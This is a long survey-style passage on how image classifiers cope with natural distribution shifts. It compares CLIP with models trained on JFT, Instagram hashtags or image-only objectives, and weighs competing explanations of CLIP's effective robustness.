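# Robustness to Distribution Shift in Large Vision Models Trained Without Contrastive Image-Text Learning

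## Distribution shifts, effective robustness and how the models are trained

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. For more than a decade, researchers have measured progress on this task mainly with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photos in 1,000 classes. It has 1.28 million training images and a validation set of 50,000 that in practice serves as the test set. Both sets come from the same collection effort, so a high score shows that a model can classify similar images, but it is weaker evidence that the model can classify photos from another source, or drawings. A distribution shift is a change in the kind of image between training and testing. Natural distribution shifts come from collecting different real images, and synthetic ones from altering existing images, for instance by adding noise.

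*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model that learns to match images with captions. Under natural distribution shifts, CLIP lost far less accuracy than ImageNet classifiers with the same ImageNet score. The result did not show why, because CLIP differed from those classifiers in its training images, its use of language, its training objective and the way it produced class predictions. Models trained on very large image collections without image-text matching share some of these features and lack others, so studying them can help identify the cause. Comparing them requires a common set of tests, a measure that separates robustness from plain accuracy, and some understanding of how each kind of model learns.

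### The ImageNet variants

Most of the evidence on natural shifts comes from five test sets, which differ considerably in what they change. Researchers still rely on them. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026), for example, uses all but ObjectNet as its natural-shift tests.

The mildest shift is ImageNet-V2, a new test set made by repeating ImageNet's collection process. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes how 10,000 new images were gathered from Flickr, using photos from a similar period and giving crowd workers the original labelling instructions. Classifiers of many kinds scored about 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and keeping only the easiest candidate photos almost fully restored the old scores. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to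 slightly harder images, rather than to a decade of tuning models to the old test set. How much of the drop is real is still disputed. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) cites a reanalysis that corrects for statistical bias in the selection of the new images and finds a drop of only 3.6%.

ImageNet-R (for "renditions") changes the style of the images. The original ImageNet annotators had instructions to accept only photos, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues instead searched Flickr for renditions of ImageNet objects, such as cartoons, origami, embroidery, tattoos and toys. Crowd workers and then graduate students filtered the results, leaving 30,000 images in 200 classes. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, misclassifies 7.9% of ordinary ImageNet photos of those 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

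Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricted the results to black and white, and cleaned them by hand. The set has 50 images per class, including flipped and rotated copies where fewer than 50 remained after cleaning.

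ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photos that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded labelled pictures from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, deleted those the classifiers recognised, and chose clear, single-object images from the rest. Of 81,413 dragonfly photos, 8,925 remained after this filtering and 80 went into the final set, which has 7,500 images in 200 classes. People can still recognise most of the images, as Hendrycks and colleagues put the accuracy of their graduate students at about 90%.

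For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, with the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint chosen at random. This avoids a bias common in web photos, which often show a chair, for example, upright, from the front and in a dining room. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On those classes, ImageNet models performed 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet. ObjectNet has no matching training set, and its terms of use forbid updating any model on its images.

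ImageNet-C is the synthetic shift usually contrasted with natural ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by applying 15 algorithmic corruptions, such as blur, fog, sensor noise and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity each. The corruptions change the pixels but not the objects or scenes.

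Three of the natural sets cover only some of ImageNet's classes, so a fair comparison takes the reference accuracy from ImageNet images of the same classes. Models score much higher on 200 easily distinguished classes than on all 1,000, and mixing the two scores would create a false gap or hide a real one.

### Effective and relative robustness

Standard accuracy confounds the simplest comparison between two models, which is to see which has the higher accuracy on the shifted test. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is one point more accurate on the shifted test because it started ten points higher, but it lost 14 points to the shift where the first lost 5.

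Their remedy is to ask what shifted accuracy one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy, and to count only the difference. They plotted 78 standard ImageNet models, trained without any special attention to robustness, with reference accuracy on one axis and shifted accuracy on the other. The points fall close to a straight line once both accuracies go through the logit function, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). This function stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a step from 90% to 95% counts for nearly twice as much as one from 50% to 60%. The fitted line gives a baseline β, which takes a reference accuracy x and returns the expected shifted accuracy:

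logit(β(x)) = a · logit(x) + b

with a and b estimated separately for each shifted test set. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β(acc_reference(f))

An ordinary model lies on the line and has ρ = 0. A model with positive ρ does better under the shift than its reference accuracy predicts, but it may still score lower there than on the reference test. A model with no gap would score the same on both tests, as people roughly do on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2.

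The example has no baseline, but we can calculate ρ using one fitted to real models. For ImageNet-V2, Recht and colleagues fitted a straight line without the logit: new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2. The line predicts 68.6% for a model with 80% original accuracy, so the first model, with 75%, has ρ = +6.4 points. It predicts 79.7% for a model with 90% original accuracy, so the second, with 76%, has ρ = −3.7 points. The second figure is only an illustration, because the best model used to fit the line had an original accuracy of 82.9%. The size of the drop is a poor substitute for ρ because the line's slope is greater than 1, which means that more accurate models are expected to lose fewer points.

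The fit is very tight for ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet, with r² of 1.00 and 0.95. ImageNet-A behaves differently because its images were filtered using a ResNet-50. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it. Above that point, Taori and colleagues found that each further percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A, so they fitted the line in two pieces with a bend at ResNet-50's accuracy. A large gain on ImageNet-A may therefore reflect little more than the model being better than ResNet-50.

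Effective robustness can also rise for a useless reason. Suppose a training trick lowers a model's standard accuracy a lot and its shifted accuracy a little. The model now sits above the line, and nobody would want it. Taori and colleagues pair ρ with a second quantity for this reason. The relative robustness of a modified model f′, made from an original model f, is the plain change in shifted accuracy:

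τ(f′) = acc_shifted(f′) − acc_shifted(f)

Their data include an example, adversarial training, which trains a network to withstand tiny worst-case changes to the pixels. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, it gave an average ρ of +6.7 points, but the average τ for ResNet-50 models was −8.5 points. An intervention is worthwhile only if both numbers are positive. Few of the 204 models in their testbed met this standard, and the main exceptions were models trained on larger and more varied data.

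The same testbed shows that synthetic tests are generally poor predictors of robustness to natural shifts. Among non-standard models, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. Shifts in style are a partial exception. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on artificially distorted images and cut its error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 53.2%, while its error on ordinary photos of the same classes barely changed. The two findings are compatible, since training on distorted textures plausibly helps with paintings and embroidery but has no obvious bearing on new Flickr photos.

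*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" for shifted accuracy divided by reference accuracy, and notes that this departs from the older definition. Reference accuracy confounds this ratio. On the ImageNet-V2 line above, an ordinary model at 60% keeps 77% of its accuracy and one at 80% keeps 86%, though neither is robust in the original sense. The value of ρ also depends on the choice of reference test, and ImageNet may not be a fair reference for models trained on other data.

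### How the backbones learn

Nearly all the large models covered here consist of a backbone, which turns an image into a list of numbers (its features), and a smaller component that turns those features into an answer. The backbone is usually a vision transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and processes them together with a class token, an extra element that gathers information about the whole image. Backbones of the same design can be trained in quite different ways.

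Label prediction, or supervised pretraining, is the oldest of these training methods. The network outputs a probability for every label on a fixed list, and training raises the probability of the right one. The labels can be noisy, as they are for the 300 million images in Google's JFT-300M, which cover 18,291 classes. Facebook researchers trained networks to predict the hashtags on up to 3.5 billion Instagram photos. Such a network learns only the distinctions that its list contains. Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs, so training on it doesn't teach a classifier to tell one sign from another.

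Contrastive image-text training uses captions instead of a fixed list of class labels. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder that map into a shared space. Each training step takes a batch of N images with their N captions, computes the similarity of all N × N image-caption combinations, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher than the mismatched ones. With CLIP's batch size of 32,768, each image forms one true pair and 32,767 mismatched ones, called negative pairs. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Radford and colleagues chose the contrastive objective for efficiency, not robustness. It reached a given zero-shot ImageNet accuracy about four times as efficiently as predicting the words of the caption.

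Self-distillation needs neither labels nor captions. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) presents DINO, a method that uses two networks of identical design, a student and a teacher. The teacher receives two large crops of an image, and the student receives those and several small ones, eight by default according to *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026). Each network outputs a probability distribution over unnamed abstract categories, and training pushes the student's distribution for one crop towards the teacher's distribution for another. A small crop of a dog's ear should lead to the same output as a view of most of the dog. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's and are not trained directly. The update is θ_teacher ← λ·θ_teacher + (1 − λ)·θ_student, with λ rising from 0.996 to 1.

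Under this arrangement, a model can meet its training objective by giving the same output for every image, a failure called collapse. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (Scardecchia, 2025) surveys ways to prevent it. SimCLR, an earlier image-only method, uses contrastive learning without text. It pulls two views of an image together and pushes views of other images away. DINO uses no negative pairs. It subtracts a running mean from the teacher's outputs, which stops any one category from dominating, and then sharpens them, which stops them from flattening into a uniform distribution. DINO needs both corrections because each alone would cause the failure that the other prevents. A model trained "without contrastive image-text learning" may therefore still be contrastive among images, though DINO is contrastive in neither sense.

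Masked prediction hides part of an image and trains a network to fill it in. In the masked autoencoder from *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the encoder receives a random quarter of the patches, and a small decoder, which is discarded after training, reconstructs the pixels of the other three quarters. The hidden part has to be that large because neighbouring patches resemble each other, so a network can fill small holes by extending lines and textures without recognising anything.

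Newer models combine these methods. DINOv2, trained at Meta (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023), adds a masked task to the DINO loss. The student has to match the teacher's features for the hidden patches, whereas a masked autoencoder reconstructs their pixels. DINOv2 also has a term that pushes each image's features away from their nearest neighbour in the batch. This makes it a little closer to contrastive learning than the original DINO, although the matching still involves no negative pairs.

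### From features to ImageNet predictions

There are three main ways to get an ImageNet score from a pretrained backbone. Fine-tuning adds a new classifier and continues training the whole network on ImageNet's labelled images. A linear probe freezes the backbone and trains only a linear classifier on its features. Zero-shot transfer uses no ImageNet training images. CLIP's text encoder turns each class name, usually inside a short phrase (a text prompt), into a vector, and CLIP assigns the image to the class whose vector is most similar to the image's own. A classifier with a large label set of its own can also classify ImageNet images without training on them if its labels map onto ImageNet's classes.

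Even plain accuracy depends heavily on whether a model is fine-tuned or evaluated with a linear probe. Kaiming He and colleagues trained masked autoencoders with decoders of different depths. After fine-tuning, the backbones trained with one-block and eight-block decoders scored 84.8% and 84.9%, but under a linear probe they scored 65.5% and 73.5%. Fine-tuning had compensated for a weakness that showed up under the linear probe. Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for judging pretraining because fine-tuning can hide such weaknesses. Caron and colleagues found both procedures sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, so they also classified each image by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the training set, which requires almost no tuning.

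The debate about CLIP began with a zero-shot result. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on seven natural shifts: the five ImageNet variants and two sets of video frames. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these sets as on the ImageNet validation set. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the existing ImageNet models, and CLIP cut the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

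They then kept the best backbone and replaced only the readout, fitting a linear classifier to the backbone's features on ImageNet's training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly below that of the zero-shot model. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-R (by 4.7 points), followed by ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet-Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). The only clear gain was on ImageNet-V2, which follows ImageNet's own collection procedure. The advantage in effective robustness almost disappeared, mostly because the baseline rose. An ordinary model that gained 9.2 points on ImageNet would have gained on the shifted sets too, and CLIP did not. Classifiers fitted to just a few labelled images per class had effective robustness between that of the zero-shot model and that of the fully fitted one, and their advantage shrank as the number of images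 grew.

Fitting a model to ImageNet need not reduce its robustness this much. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) averages the weights of the zero-shot and the fine-tuned CLIP. The averaged model keeps or improves on the fine-tuned model's ImageNet accuracy and beats the zero-shot model under shift by 1 to 9 points. Measured robustness therefore depends on both the backbone and the readout, and a zero-shot CLIP differs from a fine-tuned classifier in both. This makes comparison hard, especially for image-only backbones such as DINO, which come without a text encoder. Unless someone trains one to fit, their ImageNet predictions have to come from labelled images, usually ImageNet's own.

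## Four explanations of CLIP's robustness and what each predicts for other models

An ordinary ImageNet classifier loses about 12 percentage points of accuracy when tested on ImageNet-V2 instead of ImageNet, while CLIP loses about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports these figures and adds that years of research on training methods had produced no gain on this test or on ObjectNet. Researchers have proposed four explanations for the difference: CLIP's varied training images, its captions and objective, the absence of any fitting to ImageNet, and flaws in the measurement.

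### Varied training images

Fang and colleagues are the main advocates of the first explanation. They considered five possible causes: the size of the training set, its distribution (which kinds of images it contains, and in what proportions), captions during training, text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss. They conclude that the distribution accounts for almost all of CLIP's robustness. In their view, language helps only indirectly, by making a varied collection of images much easier to assemble. Web images come with text, so nobody has to label them consistently.

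Dataset size alone does not explain CLIP's robustness. Training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted sets together, so the model moves along the usual line relating the two accuracies and its effective robustness stays the same. More images should therefore increase effective robustness only if they differ in kind from the existing ones. This fits what Taori and colleagues found before CLIP, that some models with extra training data had no effective robustness.

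The most direct evidence comes from training on the same images in different ways. Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, and a CLIP model trained on these pairs was no more robust than a classifier trained on the same images with labels. They also trained a model on only the images from YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr photos, then trained it to classify the 11% of photos whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average under shift, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on the same data. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) introduced JANuS, a dataset with labels and captions for 100 classes. A ResNet-50 trained with labels on 2.4 million images roughly matched a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million, in both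 accuracy and average accuracy under shift. But these experiments involve either low accuracy or few classes, so testing whether the pattern holds for strong models requires the large model families.

In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) describe the cause of CLIP's robustness as known and look for its traces in the model's features. That seems premature, if only because "diverse" could refer to viewpoints, backgrounds, countries or drawing styles, and Fang and colleagues don't establish which of these matters.

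### Captions and the contrastive objective

A label gives only an object's category, whereas a caption can also mention its colour, what it is doing and what is behind it. Radford and colleagues made this argument for language as a training signal in general. They collected CLIP's data by searching for text that contained any of 500,000 queries, while the earlier Instagram models had, by their count, only 1,000 classes. Results up to 2021 also seemed to favour language, because no label-trained model had shown robustness gains as large as CLIP's at high accuracy, even though the largest Instagram dataset had nearly nine times as many images.

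Feuer and colleagues attribute this view to Radford and colleagues, but the CLIP paper mentions language only as one possible cause of robustness, alongside the large and varied dataset. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues later gave the firmest defence in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023). They accept that varied images help, but argue that the contrastive loss and detailed captions are also crucial, and prove this for a simplified model with linear encoders.

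Suppose nearly every cow in the training photos stands on grass. Cows vary a lot and grass varies little, so a classifier that only has to output "cow" can do well by detecting green. Xue and colleagues represent each image by two numbers, one for the animal and one for the background, each centred on +1 or −1. The two signs nearly always agree in training but are unrelated in the real world. A classifier trained on labels then gets at most two thirds of real-world images right. Where the signs disagree, it gets at most one third right, which is worse than guessing.

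Contrastive training sets a harder task, because the model has to match each cow photo to its own caption and not to the caption of another cow. The details of the animal become useful for this. In the simplified model, the similarity between an image and the text prompt for class y′ (+1 or −1) is approximately

(1 + σ²) · y′ · z_animal + (2p − 1) · y′ · z_background

where σ² is the variance of the animal feature within a class and p is the share of training images in which the signs agree. With σ = 1 and p close to 1, the animal gets a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 1. Accuracy is then at least 81%, when no classifier could exceed 85%, and it is 69% on the images where the signs disagree. If the captions name the cow without describing it, the σ² term disappears from the weight. Animal and background then count equally, and accuracy on the disagreeing images falls to about 50%.

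Captions can also carry information from one class to another. Photos labelled "tree" mostly show green leaves, but a photo of a wolf may have bare trees in the background. A caption that mentions those trees weakens the association between trees and green, which the label "wolf" cannot do. In a second simplified model of this effect, Xue and colleagues give an example in which label training reaches at most 60% and contrastive training can reach 100%. But with the numbers from that example, their guarantee of 100% requires more than 3,584 classes, each with features that also appear in the others. The advantage disappears if the captions contain only the class labels.

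Xue and colleagues' tests on real images are more modest than their theory. For the main comparison, they trained small three-layer networks on top of frozen encoders, using two captioned datasets. The contrastive models had higher effective robustness but lower accuracy on images like their training data, so accuracy under shift looked about the same for both kinds of training. They expect the advantage to grow with more data.

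Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* that the benefit of captions depends on the captions themselves and on the size of the dataset. They compared CLIP with SimCLR, the most similar image-only method, using the same images and matched settings. After training on about 120,000 images with careful human descriptions, CLIP averaged 57.5% and SimCLR 56.0% in linear probes on 12 other datasets. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when training drew at random from five captions per image. With Flickr captions, however, CLIP was worse than SimCLR below roughly 500,000 training images and better above that, where giving SimCLR extra images did not close the gap. These scores measure how well features transfer to new tasks, which is related to effective robustness but not the same.

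Defenders of the language explanation can use the threshold to argue that the captions in Fang and colleagues' version of ImageNet, which has Flickr text and fewer than 500,000 images, may have been too few and too poor to help. Fang and colleagues partly anticipated this objection. They repeated the experiment starting from OpenAI's own text encoder, already trained on 400 million captions, which raised accuracy but not effective robustness. The objection keeps some force because a better encoder could not make the Flickr captions more descriptive.

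The contrastive loss alone is a weaker explanation. Fang and colleagues tested SimCLRv2 and two related image-only methods, all pretrained on ImageNet, and found little or no effective robustness. They also varied CLIP's text prompts in over a hundred ways, including adding random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2 shows why. A model with 70% accuracy on ImageNet and 60% on ImageNet-V2 has an effective robustness of +2.5 points. If random guesses replace a fifth of its answers, its accuracy falls to about 56% and 48%, but its effective robustness rises to +6.0 points.

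### No fitting to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues proposed the third explanation themselves. A classifier trained on ImageNet can learn regularities that hold only in that dataset, such as a typical background for some object, which raise its ImageNet score but don't help on other datasets. A zero-shot model hasn't trained on ImageNet's images, so it shouldn't be able to exploit those regularities. In a footnote, they add that it can still exploit misleading patterns that its own training data shares with the test data.

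Radford and colleagues (2021) thought it reasonable to expect that CLIP is more robust because it wasn't trained on ImageNet, but said their results don't prove this. Their main evidence is that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but didn't raise average accuracy under distribution shift. They asked the developers of the JFT and Instagram models to run the same comparison, since results for these models had usually been reported only after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Andreassen and colleagues (2021) found that effective robustness falls almost steadily during fine-tuning.

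The matched-data experiments of Fang and colleagues don't rule out this explanation. Their robust models had trained on images from outside ImageNet, and their non-robust ones had trained on ImageNet images, with or without captions. This design separates the effect of images from that of language, but it can't show whether the robust models benefited from varied images or just from images that weren't ImageNet's.

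Other results suggest that training on ImageNet does limited harm to robustness. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, trained CLIP on about 200 million web images, with and without 1.1 million ImageNet training images mixed in. Adding the ImageNet images raised scores by 6.5 points on ImageNet and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but changed them by only −0.8 to +1.7 points on the other four variants. The linear classifier showed much the same pattern, which supports the idea that part of what a model learns from ImageNet is useful only there. But the model trained with ImageNet images remained far more robust than ordinary classifiers. Crabbé and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced CLIP's effective robustness but left a significant part of it for almost every pretraining dataset.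 The explanation therefore accounts more plausibly for why robustness shrinks than for where it comes from.

### Measurement

The fourth explanation is that the comparison itself may be misleading, for either of two reasons. The first is the choice of reference test. ImageNet's test set matches the training data only for models trained on ImageNet. A model trained on other data may score low on ImageNet for that reason alone, which makes its accuracy under shift look surprisingly good. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that CLIP models trained on YFCC looked more robust than ImageNet models when ImageNet was the reference, but mostly less robust when the reference was a test set from YFCC. They cautiously suggest that this may explain the gains reported for CLIP.

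The other version of this explanation is that web training data already contains images like those in the shifted tests. For example, a model trained on web images has seen many sketches, which are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues made a similar argument about CLIP. It reached only 88% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that resemble almost nothing in its training data, and a simple classifier on raw pixels did better. They concluded that CLIP does little to solve brittle generalisation and instead relies on a dataset so varied that most test images will be familiar.

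The evidence is against the simplest version of this claim, that CLIP is robust because it has seen near-copies of the test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how similar each ImageNet-Sketch image was to the closest ImageNet training image. They then removed the 8.3 million web images in CLIP's training data that were more similar to a test image than that, and retrained CLIP. Its accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while ordinary models with the same ImageNet accuracy would score about 14%.

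But removing near-copies leaves many other sketches in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that removed almost all renditions, such as sketches and art. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photos from renditions, and extracted 57 million images that were almost all photos. A CLIP model trained on these images scored 17.8% on renditions, against 39.6% for one trained on a random sample of the same size. On photos it scored slightly higher (39.7% against 37.0%). Replacing 13 million of the photos with renditions raised the score on renditions to 40.8%. The researchers conclude that CLIP's robustness to sketches and art comes largely from training on such images.

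But the photo-only model kept its full effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. The 2023 study had found that the web images were not noticeably closer to these three tests than ImageNet's training images were. Familiar images therefore explain much of the advantage on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but they have not been shown to explain it on the other three.

### Predictions for four kinds of model

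Classifiers that learn from JFT labels or hashtags are trained on varied images without captions, and researchers can either fit them to ImageNet or use them zero-shot. Image-only models are pretrained without captions or labels, and the table assumes that they predict through a linear probe trained on ImageNet. Each entry in the table is the effective robustness we would expect, with ImageNet as the reference, if that explanation alone accounted for CLIP's robustness.

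| Explanation | JFT or hashtag classifier, fitted to ImageNet | Same classifier, zero-shot | Image-only model, web images | Image-only model, curated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied training images | High | High | High | High if curation keeps the variety |
| Captions with a contrastive objective | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none | Little or none |
| No fitting to ImageNet | Little or none | High | Little or none | Little or none |
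| Wrong reference test | Little or none | High, but gone with a fairer reference | Little or none | Little or none |
| Shifted kinds of image in the training data | High only on those kinds | High only on those kinds | High only on those kinds | High only on kinds that curation keeps |

The zero-shot classifier is the strongest test of the language explanation. If it matched CLIP's effective robustness at a similar ImageNet accuracy, captions could not be necessary for that robustness, although they might still increase it in models trained on the same images. Hashtags make the test slightly less clear because they are words people chose to describe their photos, so JFT's fixed classes provide a better test. If the zero-shot classifier instead behaved like an ordinary ImageNet model, that would be strong evidence against the first and third explanations, because it was trained on varied images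 and has not been fitted to ImageNet.

Fitting the classifier to ImageNet distinguishes between two explanations, that robustness comes from varied training images and that it comes from avoiding ImageNet. High robustness after full fitting would refute the strict claim that robustness depends on avoiding ImageNet. If most of the robustness disappeared, varied training images could not be sufficient, and results from CLIP's linear classifier already suggest this. The amount of fitting matters because a short fine-tuning run with a low learning rate may leave the backbone almost unchanged.

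A robustness gain that persists after also accounting for accuracy on images like the model's own training data would count against the reference-test explanation. The claim about familiar images would fail if a model did well on a kind of image that its training set demonstrably lacked. Few datasets allow this second check, because it requires searching the training images.

Few researchers hold only one of these views. Xue and colleagues combine the second and third, arguing that a linear classifier trained on labels would bring back the weakness that captions remove. The first and third are also compatible. Varied images could produce robust features, and fitting to ImageNet could then teach the classifier to use them less robustly. This combination predicts high robustness for the zero-shot JFT or hashtag classifier and lower but still positive robustness for the other three cases.

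A poor robustness result for an image-only model would be hard to interpret on its own, because three of the explanations in the table predict it. The ImageNet probe could also be the cause, rather than the missing captions, so a fair comparison would test CLIP with the same probe. If CLIP were still more robust, the reason could be its captions or its training images, and separating the two would require models trained on the same images.

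## Classifiers trained on JFT and Instagram, then fitted to ImageNet

Before CLIP, Google and Facebook had trained large classifiers on varied images without captions. Google used the labels in its JFT collection, and Facebook used Instagram hashtags. Researchers mostly tested these models after fitting them to ImageNet, so any robustness they found was what remained after that step.

### What the two collections contain

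Google has never released JFT, so outsiders depend on its descriptions of the dataset. Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, trace JFT-300M to the data behind Google's image search. An algorithm labelled the images using signals from web pages, links between them and user feedback. It started with more than a billion image-label pairs and kept 375 million, chosen to favour correct labels. About 20% of these are wrong, and nobody knows how many correct labels are missing. For example, the algorithm sometimes confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. The categories also differ greatly in size. JFT-300M has more than 2 million images of flowers but only 131 of train conductors, and over 3,000 categories have fewer than 100 images.

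Because a JFT image can have several labels, the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each category. Sun and colleagues used a hand-designed hierarchy to fill in some of the missing labels, so that an image labelled "apple" also counts as "fruit".

Facebook's procedure was simpler. In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) chose a list of hashtags and downloaded public Instagram photos tagged with at least one of them. They then used WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, to merge hashtags for the same thing, such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos, and discarded hashtags not on the list. A list of about 1,500 hashtags that match the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes yielded 940 million photos, and a list of about 17,000 that match WordNet nouns yielded up to 3.5 billion. Facebook researchers later assembled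 a similar set of 3.6 billion photos.

A few hashtags are extremely common and most are rare, so a handful of popular ones would dominate training if they were sampled at their natural frequencies. Mahajan and colleagues therefore sampled the common ones in proportion to the square root of their frequency, so that a hashtag 100 times as frequent as another appears only 10 times as often. Compared with natural sampling, this raised the ImageNet accuracy of a linear probe by 5 to 6 points. Replacing a quarter of all hashtags with random ones lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

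The choice of hashtag list affects how to interpret the robustness results. The networks that Facebook released, which outside researchers then tested, were trained on the 1,500 hashtags aligned with ImageNet. Their training photos therefore covered ImageNet's own categories from a very different source, rather than a much wider range of categories. Mahajan and colleagues found that this shorter list gave better ImageNet accuracy, while the longer one was better for tasks with many more classes.

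Both collections overlap with ImageNet. Mahajan and colleagues found duplicates of 0.30% of ImageNet's validation images in their Instagram data, and they cite 1.78% for JFT-300M. These duplicates inflate the reference accuracy, so if anything they make effective robustness look slightly lower than it is.

### Small gains on new photos, large gains on renditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, 30 of which were trained with substantial extra data. The extra images came from Instagram, JFT, the Flickr collection YFCC, the labelled web dataset OpenImages, or the parts of ImageNet outside its usual 1,000 classes. Among models more accurate than a ResNet-50, the main outliers above the baseline on new photo collections such as ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet came from this group. However, they were only slightly above it, and some models in the group had no advantage. The table gives the values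 for ImageNet-V2.

| Model | Extra training data | ImageNet accuracy | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet images in 11,000 classes | 76.2% | +2.09 |
| ResNeXt-101, four sizes | About 1 billion Instagram photos with hashtags | 82.7–85.4% | +1.26 to +1.59 |
| EfficientNet-L2 (Noisy Student) | JFT-300M images without their labels | 88.3% | +1.11 |
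| ResNet-101 | JFT-300M images with their labels | 79.2% | −0.23 |
| BiT ResNets, five sizes | ImageNet images from its full set of 21,841 classes | 80.4–85.2% | −1.35 to −0.31 |

Ordinary ImageNet models scatter around the baseline by up to about a point, so +1.5 would be weak evidence of robustness for a single network. The Instagram result is more convincing because four networks of different sizes all landed a similar distance above the baseline. The gains are still modest. Noisy Student's 1.11 points reduce its expected accuracy drop on ImageNet-V2 from 8.6 points to 7.5, whereas zero-shot CLIP roughly halves the drop.

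The ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes has the highest effective robustness in the table, but this value is the least useful. An ordinary ResNet-152 in the same testbed has an ImageNet accuracy of 78.3% and an effective robustness of +0.27. Based on the line that Recht and colleagues fitted for ImageNet-V2, the ordinary model should score about half a point higher on the shifted test than the 11,000-class model. The extra classes raised effective robustness without raising accuracy under shift, which is what relative robustness is meant to detect.

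Results on ImageNet-R were very different. Models trained with extra data reached up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, and the best were the Instagram networks and Noisy Student. DeepAugment, the image-distortion method that Hendrycks and colleagues designed alongside ImageNet-R, reached 11.2 points when combined with another augmentation method. But extra data did not always help on ImageNet-R either, and several networks trained on YFCC or the full ImageNet had effective robustness near or below zero.

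Part of this contrast arises because ImageNet-V2 leaves less room for improvement. An ordinary model with 85% accuracy on ImageNet loses only about 10 points on ImageNet-V2, so a gain of 29 points is impossible there. But the two results also differ greatly as shares of the accuracy lost. The Instagram networks recover around an eighth of the expected loss on ImageNet-V2, while 29 points would be about half of ResNet-50's 56-point gap on ImageNet-R.

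The most likely reason is that the extra data contains renditions, since no one filtered drawings and paintings out of the Instagram photos as ImageNet's annotators did. Taori and colleagues raised this possibility and asked the creators of the Instagram dataset how many renditions it contains, but had no figure when they published. In later experiments with CLIP, removing renditions from the training images more than halved accuracy on renditions, which makes the explanation more plausible for hashtag models too. Nobody outside the two companies can check directly, since the images aren't available in bulk.

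### The same network with and without the extra images

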